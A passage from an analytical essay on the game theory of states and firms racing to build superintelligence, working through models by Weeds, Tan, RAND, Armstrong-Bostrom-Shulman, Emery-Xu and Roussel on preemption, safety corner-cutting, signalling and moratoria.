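Waiting can also be worthwhile without any learning if the state uses the time to make the technology safer. If a period of safety research cuts the chance of the bad outcome from 50 to 30 per cent, building afterwards is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 80), or about 41, even if nobody can tell whether this system will go wrong.

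Arrow and Fisher assume that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption is only partly true of AI. Researchers can study existing systems during a pause, but some dangers may appear only in more capable ones. A pause that stopped all work would prevent researchers from gathering some of the evidence that was supposed to justify it, so a state that wants to learn has a reason to keep building small test systems.

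The prospect of better science doesn't always justify more restraint in the meantime. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a good that is free to consume but may prove toxic, with damage that grows with the total amount consumed. They compare two economies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects to learn more about it. That economy has a reason to delay cutting consumption, because it will later know how much it needs to cut. But it also has a reason to cut back now, because consuming more while it waits increases the risk it carries into the future.

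Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. If v(c) is the value of consuming c, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′. Prudence, which measures how much people save against a riskier future, is −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues show that expected learning leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion.

A common family of value functions assumes that people dislike a given percentage risk equally at every level of wealth. Under these functions, expecting to learn more about a suspect good is a reason to consume less of it today only for people who are fairly willing to take risks. Someone on the boundary would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved her wealth. Someone who would refuse that bet should consume more of the good today if she expects scientists to learn more about it tomorrow. Gollier and colleagues call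 the conditions for precaution "quite restrictive but plausible".

Their model describes asbestos or carbon dioxide better than a technology with a decisive threshold, where one deployment may do all the damage. But it shows that irreversible harm and a promise of better science aren't enough to determine when to act. They also note Charles Kolstad's point that spending on pollution control can be irreversible too, since a society that later learns the damage is small can't immediately recover its investment. A state that pauses alone has a similar problem, because learning that the technology is safer than expected won't restore any lead it has lost.

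### A rival in the meantime

Let h be the chance that a rival takes the prize while the state waits, and suppose the state loses 50 if that happens. Waiting is then worth 45(1 − h) − 50h, which is more than the 10 from building now as long as h is below about 37 per cent.

The chance that the rival finishes within the period, h, is usually smaller than the chance that it is racing, q, because a rival that races may not finish in time. If q is 60 per cent and a racing rival has a one-in-four chance of finishing within the period, h is only 15 per cent. The state should then wait, even though it thinks the rival is probably cheating. It may have to decide differently next year, when the rival is closer to finishing.

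Now suppose the state knows less about the technology, so that the payoffs are +190 and −170. Building now is still worth 10 on average, but waiting undisturbed is worth 85.5, because the state can keep the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. Waiting is now better as long as h is below 56 per cent. So if time will resolve the uncertainty about the technology, greater uncertainty favours waiting, even when a rival may move first.

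A higher chance of being beaten favours haste, but uncertainty about that chance makes no difference here to a state that maximises its expected payoff. If such a state thinks h is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent, it should act as if h were 30 per cent, because the value of waiting falls linearly as h rises. A state using one of the worst-case rules from the previous section would plan for 50 per cent instead.

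When the test is less accurate, waiting is worthwhile only if a rival is less likely to move first. With the original payoffs and a test that is right three times out of four, waiting is worth about 25 if no rival moves first, and h has to be below about 20 per cent for waiting to be worthwhile.

These figures also assume that the bad outcome harms only whoever builds. If it harms everyone, waiting is worth less, because a rival can cause the disaster that the state is waiting to avoid. When a rival builds without waiting, the state then loses 50 if the technology works and 80 if it doesn't, or 65 on average, so the limit on h falls from 37 to 32 per cent. With the wider payoffs, it falls from 56 to 39 per cent. Spreading the payoffs further while keeping the average at 10 would raise the limit towards 100 per cent if the harm were private, but never above about 47 per cent if it were shared.

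### Moving first because the other side might

So far we have assumed that the rival doesn't respond to what the state does, but a real rival also decides when to move based on what it expects the state to do. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied this problem in 1985 for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If the first firm to adopt would do better than the second, the second has a reason to adopt slightly before the first. The planned date gets earlier until leading and following are equally good, and by then the competition has eliminated the benefit of waiting.

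*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) adds uncertainty to this contest. In the model, two firms can each start research toward the same patent. The patent's value changes randomly over time, and a firm that has started research makes the discovery at an unpredictable time.

Suppose a project costs 10, research succeeds as soon as it starts, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the patent's value has no upward or downward trend. Under Weeds's formulas, a lone firm should wait until the patent is worth about 19 if its volatility is 20 per cent a year, or about 33 if its volatility is 40 per cent. With two firms, the first starts when the patent is worth only 10, whatever the volatility, because preemption eliminates all the option value.

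When discovery takes longer, Weeds finds a second possible outcome, in which both firms wait even longer than a lone firm would. A firm that starts early gets a temporary head start but also provokes its rival into starting sooner, so each may hold back for fear of setting off a patent race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the course, until one breaks away near the end and the sprint begins.

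This mutual delay becomes more likely as the patent's value grows more volatile and as discovery slows. Competing firms facing uncertainty therefore don't always have reason to hurry. Weeds finds that these firms even start later than they would if they planned their research together, because partners would start one project earlier and add the second later.

Two of the conditions behind mutual delay may not hold for superintelligence. First, a competitor must still have a chance after its rival pulls ahead, and it would lose that chance if the leader quickly crossed a decisive threshold. Second, competitors must be able to observe each other. Weeds assumes that each firm knows when the other has started, so a firm can't avoid provoking its rival by starting in secret.

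### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this theory to a race between two states for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Tan argues that if a catastrophe would harm both states equally, its size does not affect when they deploy. A larger catastrophe only widens the range of conditions under which a state will deploy at an expected loss.

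Let V be the value of a working system, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of V that goes to the follower. Tan uses the probability that the system is aligned with its makers' goals, which is 1 − r in the notation used here. The first state to deploy can expect

(1 − S)(1 − r)V − rD − I

and the follower can expect

S(1 − r)V − rD

The expected cost of ruin, rD, appears in both. When a state asks whether it would rather lead or follow, the two costs cancel, and it prefers to lead if V is above the preemption threshold

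I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − r))

Leading is worth more than nothing only above a different threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

(I + rD) / ((1 − S)(1 − r))

Suppose deployment costs 10, the follower gets nothing, r is 50 per cent and D is 200. The thresholds are then 20 and 220. If V is 100, the leader can expect to lose 60 and the follower 100, so each would rather lead. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D to 400 raises the upper threshold to 420 and leaves the lower one at 20.

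The region exists whenever the first threshold is below the second. This simplifies to

D > SI / ((1 − 2S)r)

so if the follower gets nothing, any positive D will do. The proof of Tan's second proposition prints a different condition, which in this notation is D > ((1 − 2S)(1 − r)V − I)/r. It can't be right as a test of whether the region exists, because it depends on the current value of V. When S is zero, it says only that V is below the survival threshold. If V were 300, for example, the printed condition would require D to be above 280, although with D at 200 there is a suicide region and 300 simply lies outside it. The mistake makes the region look rarer than the model implies, so correcting it helps Tan's case. The next proposition has a smaller slip, a reversed sign in the formula for the region's width.

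Tan's title and literature review place the paper in the tradition of Weeds, and V changes randomly in the model. But neither threshold depends on V's volatility. Tan acknowledges this and explains that the thresholds come from comparing the two payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan leaves valuing the option to wait for future research. The paper is therefore about shared ruin and doesn't show that uncertainty itself speeds up a race, and a state that knew r and D exactly would be in the same position.

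The probability of ruin, r, still matters in the model, even though the loss from ruin cancels out. A leader that ruins the world collects no prize, so raising r from 50 to 90 per cent raises the preemption threshold from 20 to 100. Tan assumes that safety research makes alignment more likely over time, with diminishing returns. If it cut r from 50 to 25 per cent, the survival threshold would fall from 220 to 80 and the preemption threshold from 20 to about 13. The region would be much smaller and would begin at a lower value of V.

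Tan also calculates when a planner who cared about both states would deploy. The planner counts ruin twice, and with the same numbers would wait until V reached 420. Even a state that ignored its rival and deployed as soon as its own expected gain was positive would deploy too early, at 220. People in other countries, who don't appear in the model, would presumably want the planner to wait longer.

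### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Tan agrees with the common view that the prospect of a larger catastrophe makes nuclear powers more careful. If each side can retaliate, a state that does not strike keeps the peace, which Tan assigns a value of zero. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + rD)/(1 − r), where r is now the chance that the strike fails to disarm the enemy. This threshold rises with D. A version of the argument for general readers, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that mutual destruction is "merely a baseline condition" in the AI race.

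But the nuclear calculation assumes that a state that waits remains at peace, while the AI calculation assumes that its rival deploys. If a nuclear power were certain that its enemy was about to launch, the damage from war would also appear on both sides of its calculation and cancel. Tan explains the difference by arguing that nobody could retaliate against the winner of an AI race. That explains why threats might not restrain a rival, but it doesn't show that the rival will deploy a system that it expects to cause its own ruin.

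### The saviour premium

The loss from ruin no longer cancels out if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts the chance of ruin at r if it deploys first and at a higher figure, r′, if its rival does. Leading then has an extra benefit of D(r′ − r), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With the numbers above, a state that puts its own risk at 50 per cent and its rival's at 55 per cent has a premium of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even if the prize were worth nothing.

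The more such a state fears ruin, the sooner it wants to deploy. Tan thinks this describes the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified joining the race partly by saying they needed to get ahead of less responsible rivals. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, although at most one of them can be right.

The formula also works in reverse. If a state puts its own risk at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50, its preemption threshold rises from 25 to 75. Honest comparisons of safety might therefore slow one of the racers down. The premium also depends on whether the rival would go ahead, so a state that thinks the chance of this is even should count only half the premium.

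### If nobody has to deploy

Tan's payoffs leave out the case where neither side deploys. The payoffs below assume that this case leaves both states where they are now, with a payoff of zero, that V is 100, and that each side has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0, 0 | −100, −60 |
| State deploys | −60, −100 | −80, −80 |

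In this stag hunt, deploying is better by 20 if the rival deploys, and waiting is better by 60 if the rival waits. A state in the suicide region should therefore wait if it thinks q, the probability that the rival deploys, is below 75 per cent. If D, the size of the catastrophe, is 1,000 instead of 200, it should wait unless q is above about 96 per cent. A larger catastrophe deters deployment unless the rival is certain to deploy.

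This comparison may overstate the case for waiting, because Tan's follower loses nothing by being subordinated. If the technology works, the follower gets zero, the same as if nobody had built it. Adding a loss of 100 for subordination lowers the limit on q from 75 to 57 per cent. More rivals also weaken the case for waiting. If each rival independently has a 20 per cent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one deploys is about 67 per cent with five rivals and about 89 per cent with ten.

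Tan answers that the race has already begun, so the opponent will accelerate by default. That might be true of the present race. But people who propose an agreed pause want to change that default, and assuming that it will stay the same doesn't refute them.

Tan has a better defence in Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning. Suppose V is rising and will eventually reach 220. A state breaks even by deploying at 220, so above that value it would deploy even if it were sure its rival would wait. A rival that expects this would do better to deploy at 219, where it expects to lose 0.5 by leading instead of 100 by following. The first state can foresee that and deploy at 218, and so on down to 20. Both states would rather wait indefinitely, but neither can count on the other to wait once deployment becomes profitable.

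This reasoning needs a starting value of V at which a side would deploy even against a waiting rival. If D is 1,000, that survival threshold is 1,020, and if nobody expects the technology to be worth that much, neither side would deploy first. The scale of the possible ruin then restrains both sides. Progress on safety would weaken that restraint by lowering the threshold, just as it makes breaking a pause more tempting. With D still at 1,000, the threshold at a 10 per cent risk of ruin is only about 122.

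The unravelling also depends on each side being able to deploy quickly and without warning. If deployment takes a year of visible preparation, neither state can jump just ahead of the other, because its rival can see the preparation and respond in time.

### When ruin outweighs the first-mover advantage

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, model two countries that each choose between developing the technology at a baseline pace and developing it faster but less safely. They find that restraint is stable if the harm to both countries is large enough. In the model, one country is certain to build the technology eventually, so restraint means keeping to the baseline pace rather than pausing.

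The first country to build the technology gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c. Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt.

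Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 per cent, so the gain is 24. The table shows one country's payoffs for a small shared cost and a larger one.

| | c = 10, rival at baseline | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 40, rival at baseline | c = 40, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 26 | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 | 44 | 20 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 whether the shared cost c is 10 or 40, because the country incurs c either way. These two columns show Tan's cancellation. If the rival stays at the baseline pace, c matters because the country can avoid it by staying there too. With c at 40, accelerating is then worse by 16. The two papers therefore agree when the rival is certain to race, and they differ because Tan treats that as the only case.

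A higher cost, c, also lets a country tolerate more doubt about its rival. The baseline pace is better as long as the chance that the rival accelerates is below 1 − 24/c. This limit is 40 per cent when c is 40, and 90 per cent when c is 240. But as in any stag hunt, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, however large c is.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's acceleration alone brings the full cost. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made the danger worse, as a second project did in the previous section. In this example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 24 to the shared cost, a country would do better to stay at the baseline pace even if its rival accelerated.

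They also consider a race that can end in any of many rounds, with countries earning something from ordinary AI products until then. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gains a net 14 in the round when somebody builds the technology. If the chance of that is 10 per cent each round, even countries that never punish each other will stay at the baseline pace as long as each earns about 1.6 more per round from ordinary products than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, each has to earn 14 more. Restraint is therefore easier when the technology seems unlikely to be built soon.

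But this requires careful development to be more profitable in the short run than rushing ahead. That could be true if customers avoid unreliable products or accidents are expensive. Companies that race to release new models presumably expect rushing to be more profitable.

Abraham and colleagues, like Tan, don't measure the quantities that decide the result. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven summarises the model of Roussel and colleagues in *The Selfish Moratorium*, which also treats whether the conditions for a self-interested moratorium currently hold as a separate question.

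### Warning shots

Tan expects a limited AI disaster to have little effect on its own, though many people hope it would frighten governments into cooperating. It might convince both sides that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't appear in the preemption threshold. If each side also believed it was the more careful one, the disaster would raise the saviour premium and speed up the race. Tan also cites a finding by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that people who take extinction more seriously may become more impatient, and so invest less in preventing it.

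This prediction depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In the RAND model, a disaster that raised both countries' estimates of c from 10 to 40 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which both countries going slowly would be an equilibrium. Each country would still go slowly only if it thought the other was likely enough to do the same.

A disaster would probably also change people's estimates of r, since it would be evidence that developers can't control their systems. Even in Tan's model, raising r from 50 to 75 per cent doubles the preemption threshold from 20 to 40. If V were already 100, though, the higher threshold would not stop either side. Tan thinks a warning shot could still help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

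### Changing the payoffs

One of Tan's proposals is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys first. The leader would have to place a large sum with an independent custodian and would lose it for deploying a system without a safety certificate. The follower pays nothing, so this cost doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the sum has to be 2D, or 400 in the example, to raise the preemption threshold to the planner's 420.

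That calculation multiplies the sum by r, as though the leader lost it only if the system proved ruinous. In Tan's description, a leader who deploys without a certificate loses the money whatever happens afterwards. If the loss is certain, the sum needed is only 2rD, or 200. The description makes more sense than the formula, because no one could collect a fine after human extinction.

Tan concedes that either sum is far too large if D stands for the end of the world. The proposal is better suited to disasters that people would survive, and Tan points out that even a smaller deposit would raise the threshold somewhat. A government could make a company pay a deposit, but it is harder to see who could make the United States or China pay one. Tan also accepts that a state might willingly forfeit its deposit if the alternative was to lose its independence.

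The other proposal is to make second place less bad. Under a windfall clause, an idea that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020, the winner would have to share its gains. Tan finds that the follower's share must be at least

rD / (I + 2rD)

for the states to wait as long as the planner would. With the example's numbers this is about 48 per cent, and it approaches half as D grows. If the two shares are equal, neither state gains anything by going first.

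Tan recommends combining this with monitoring, because monitoring alone could be dangerous near the end of a race. A state with proof that its rival was years from finishing could take its time, but if the proof showed that the rival was about to finish, the state might deploy whatever it had, however unsafe. The state would have much less reason to do that if it could expect almost half of the prize anyway.

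Tan's race is dangerous because the winner dominates everyone else, but that dominance would also let the winner refuse to share. The follower would be relying on a promise it could no longer enforce. It might believe the promise if it held its share before deployment, for example as joint owner of the project, with its own staff in the building and a veto over when to switch the system on. The two states would then have to agree on joint control before either had a decisive lead.

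## How doubt about a rival's motives and progress changes behaviour

Two states negotiating joint control before either has a decisive lead must each guess whether the other wants to dominate or only to avoid domination, and how close it is to building the technology. Because the rival is guessing too, a state that prepares for the worst may give a hesitant rival a reason to race.

### The security dilemma

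In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma. Few weapons are useful only for defence, so a state that arms to protect itself also makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in turn, the first state takes this as proof of hostility, and all end up spending more without gaining any safety. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

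AI seems to meet both conditions. A data centre that trains a model to repair security holes in a country's own software could also train one to attack a rival's software. And if the technology has a decisive threshold, whoever crosses it first has the advantage.

Jervis described the security dilemma as a stag hunt, but Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, argue that if both governments know for certain that they are in a stag hunt, it isn't clear why they can't both hold back. Jervis attributed the arms spiral partly to leaders who don't understand it. Baliga and Sjöström show that leaders who understand it perfectly can still fall into it if each has a small doubt about the other's preferences.

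### A chain of fear

In one model of an arms race, each government knows its own preferences but not its rival's. A few of the governments it might face are hawks, which would arm whatever the other side did. All the others would prefer that nobody armed, but they differ in how much risk they will accept of being unarmed against an armed rival. A nervous government might arm if it saw a 1 per cent chance that its rival would, while a relaxed one might wait until the chance reached 90 per cent.

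Suppose that 1 per cent of possible governments are hawks, and that each percentage point added to the chance of the rival arming persuades another 1.5 per cent of governments to arm. Every government knows that it faces at least a 1 per cent chance of meeting a hawk. That persuades 1.5 per cent of them to arm, which brings the total to 2.5 per cent. The chance of meeting an armed rival is now 2.5 per cent, which persuades a few more governments, and the total rises to about 5 per cent. It then rises to 8, 13, 21, 32, 49 and 75 per cent, and at the next step every government arms.

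Leaders can go through all of this reasoning before anyone has built anything. Both sides may arm even when each is 99 per cent sure that the other isn't a hawk.

Suppose instead that each added percentage point leads only another 0.5 per cent of governments to arm, and that the remaining governments would arm only if they were practically certain that the rival would. The chain goes from 1 per cent to 1.5 and 1.75, and levels off at 2. Mutual arming is still an equilibrium, since a government that is sure its rival will arm will arm too, but a few hawks no longer make it inevitable.

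Both examples have the same number of hawks but differ in how many governments are nearly hawkish. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which states are either greedy or only want security. If greedy states are rare enough in his model, security seekers have no reason to arm, because no states fall between the two types to spread the fear.

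In a race to superintelligence, a government's limit is its threshold for q, which was 25 per cent in one of the earlier stag hunts and 89 per cent in another. A government that thinks ruin unlikely enough would race even against a rival that was certain to pause, which makes it a hawk even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Limits vary so much that some governments could easily be nearly hawkish. This variation also suggests that convincing evidence about the technology's dangers could make some hawks willing to pause.

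### Whether talking helps

A treaty that nobody can enforce is only talk, and there is good reason to expect it to fail. Every government, even one that plans to arm, wants its rival to stay unarmed. All of them would therefore claim to be peaceful, so the claim gives a rival no reason to believe it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a similar argument about the stag hunt in 1990.

Baliga and Sjöström find a way to avoid this in a model with three kinds of government. A very tough one always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure that the rival will. A fairly tough one wants to do whatever the rival does, so it most fears guessing wrong. Before choosing, each government can call itself a dove or a hawk, with no penalty for either message.

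In the paper's equilibrium, very tough and normal governments both say "dove", because that message gives them the best chance of an unarmed rival. The fairly tough government says "hawk", which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the doubt about what the rival will do. This government values that certainty more than a better chance of an unarmed rival.

The messages help because they separate the fairly tough governments, which would have passed the fear along, from the rest. Suppose that 1 per cent of governments are very tough, 10 per cent fairly tough and 89 per cent normal. If both sides say "dove", neither is fairly tough, so the chance that the other is very tough is 1 in 90. That is too small to frighten a normal government into arming.

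If hawks are rare enough, talk of this kind can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. But there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, and the theory doesn't determine which one real governments would reach. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the model in a laboratory. Communication made players less likely to arm, even in a version where the theory predicts that everyone arms without it. In further experiments, Khan tested whether a third party could provoke conflict by recommending a strategy to the players. Aggression rose in some versions, but never by a statistically significant amount.

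Baliga and Sjöström say that talk is useful in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, and that it is irrelevant to decisions about starting a war if striking first brings a large advantage. This exception need not cover superintelligence, even if there is a decisive threshold, because a state that was certain to win would still prefer mutual restraint if it considered ruin bad enough. The assumption that hawks are rare is harder to accept, because a government needs only a low estimate of r to become one.

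### Gestures that a cheat would not make

Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, considers signals that require some sacrifice. A signal can reassure a rival if a state that means to keep its word would send it but one that means to cheat would not.

A state can give its rival good reason to trust that it will pause by visibly doing something that would leave a cheat worse off. Suppose it can send a tenth of its advanced chips to a neutral country. An honest state doesn't need the chips during a pause, so it loses only 0.5 by sending them. With the earlier hare-and-stag payoffs, it gains 1 if this persuades its rival to pause, because it gets 4 instead of 3. A cheat needs the chips for its secret project, so it loses 2.5 by sending them. That is more than the 2 it gains with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, where deceiving its rival gets it 4 instead of 2.

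If the state sends only one chip in a hundred, a cheat will do the same, because it loses about 0.25 and gains 2. Small sacrifices therefore don't show that a state is honest. A cheat also has more to gain from winning its rival's trust than an honest state does, so even a large sacrifice works as a signal only if a cheat would lose more by making it than an honest state would.

Large gestures are also risky, because a state that sends away half its chips may be unable to catch up if its rival turns out to be racing. The less the state trusts its rival, the smaller the gesture it can risk, and that gesture may be too small to convince anyone.

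### When rivals know each other's progress

Rivals who know each other's motives may still not know who is ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) examine how this uncertainty affects the care that competing teams take, and conclude that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities, including their own.

Each team in their model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values a disaster at 0, its own successful AI at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret e as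 how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster, so an e of 0.4 means 40 per cent as bad.

Suppose two teams know that one leads the other by 0.3, and that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, so e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win by choosing just under 0.5. That would give it about an even chance of a successful AI, which is much better than losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay in front, which results in a 70 per cent chance of disaster. It doesn't go lower because at that point the laggard could overtake only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain.

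More generally, the laggard gives up if losing is at least as good as overtaking. If the leader's safety is s and its lead is Δ, losing is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard and overtaking is worth just under s − Δ. So the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. A narrow lead is dangerous because the laggard can overtake by reducing its safety only slightly.

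Teams that don't know even their own capabilities behave more carefully. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent, which adds about 0.05 to its expected payoff. But it also adds a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.05. The team gains nothing by reducing safety, so both teams choose full safety.

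The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher μ means capability matters more and corner-cutting less.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

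In the third row, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2. Such a team wins only if its rival is also below 2, and there is a 25 per cent chance that both are. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the gap is less than 1, which happens about 44 per cent of the time.

The pattern reverses in the last row, where enmity is lower, capability matters less, and sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer than keeping it private. The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With e at 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent for five ignorant teams and zero for two.

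In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were almost completely ignorant, because the researchers knew what resources they had but had no idea how hard the problem was. That is less true now that companies publish test scores for each new model and can see how much they gain from more computing power.

Lowering enmity makes the race safer at every level of information. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which the winner gives part of its gains to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the teams consider this spending 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the effect is the same as lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.625. A leader ahead by 0.3 can then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues also find that teams which join before they know who is ahead would rarely want to leave once they find out. As with Tan's proposal, though, the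 other teams have to trust the winner to pay.

### When luck plays a part

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest in which the weaker side can get lucky. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first wins with probability

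1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20.

They find that publishing capabilities usually lowers the risk. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

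In the model, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and states that discover a narrow one cut their precautions to get ahead. A narrow gap does less damage when luck plays a large part, because giving up some safety then improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, and even evenly matched states remain fairly careful. As luck matters more, safety improves more slowly if each state knows only its own strength, because a state that knows it is weak still suspects that it is behind and takes risks to catch up.

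The two papers disagree mainly because Armstrong and colleagues study only the most decisive race possible. Even in that race, the harm from information can be small. For example, with the settings from Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49 per cent whether capabilities are private or public. The two papers agree that a race is at least as safe when states don't know their own capabilities as when they do.

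It is hard to say how decisive the race to superintelligence is, meaning how much a small lead helps. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where researchers are still looking for something that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one or the race is nearly over. They warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could make states cut corners for no good reason. But if companies can now improve their systems mostly by scaling up methods that already work, a small lead probably helps more than it did. Disclosing capabilities would then be safest early in the race and could become dangerous near the end.

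A wide gap between rivals can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. A state that would hate to lose, and is unlikely to win by being careful, has little to lose by being reckless, so telling it how far behind it is could be a mistake.

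The loser's tests can also cause a disaster. This is likely with AI, since both sides would be training and testing dangerous systems before either won. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include this risk in their model, both states become less careful, because a state that takes precautions alone bears the resulting disadvantage in the race, while its rival's carelessness can still ruin it. If enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its capability, and both states' precautions matter equally for preventing a disaster, each may choose a safety level 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered.

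### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues use a similar contest to model the choice between racing and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of ruin, while pausing removes the risk but makes winning less likely. They find four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, in Subversion only the laggard races, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each would pause if it expected the other to, as in a stag hunt.

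Which world the states are in depends on how bad ruin is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead the leader is, and a quantity σ that Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. The table uses their formulas for two equally capable states. Winning is worth 1, subordination 0 and ruin −D.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a racing state beats a pausing one | 82% | 68% |
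| D above which a state pauses if its rival does | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| D above which a state pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

With σ at 0.1, the states are in Preemption if D is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. Doubling σ lowers both limits, so a state that considers ruin three times as bad as winning is good (D = 3) would move from Trust to Safe Harmony and would no longer need to trust its rival.

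A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states paused. If D is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. The laggard joins the pause only if D is above about 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that confidence in the feasibility of superintelligence encourages racing, and that moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. Their formulas support a narrower claim. The two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so somebody always builds superintelligence in this model. The uncertainty parameter, σ, therefore measures how much luck decides who builds it, rather than whether it can be built. It is the inverse of decisiveness, m, so moving σ from 0.1 to 0.2 is the same as moving m from 10 to 5. The result is close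 to Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that states have less reason to take risks when taking them is less likely to bring victory.

Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built would not change any state's best choice here. If there were an even chance that nobody could build it, racing would be half as likely to bring victory and half as likely to bring ruin. Such doubt would favour pausing only if racing were expensive in itself.

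The assumption that pausing removes all risk also strengthens the case for a moratorium. In this model, one state eventually wins even if both pause, and its win is always safe. If the technology still carried a 5 per cent risk after a pause, the level of D at which two equal states could sustain a mutual pause would rise modestly, from 1.6 to about 2.0 with σ at 0.1, so the argument still holds.

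Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards conditions in which pausing is rational, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October. These are signs of concern, but they are weak evidence of how China's leaders weigh ruin against losing the race, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

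The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. The institute organised the 2023 letter and in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and it produced some of the polling the paper cites. These connections don't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to be careful with the claim that opinion is moving towards the authors' position.

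### Racing for money

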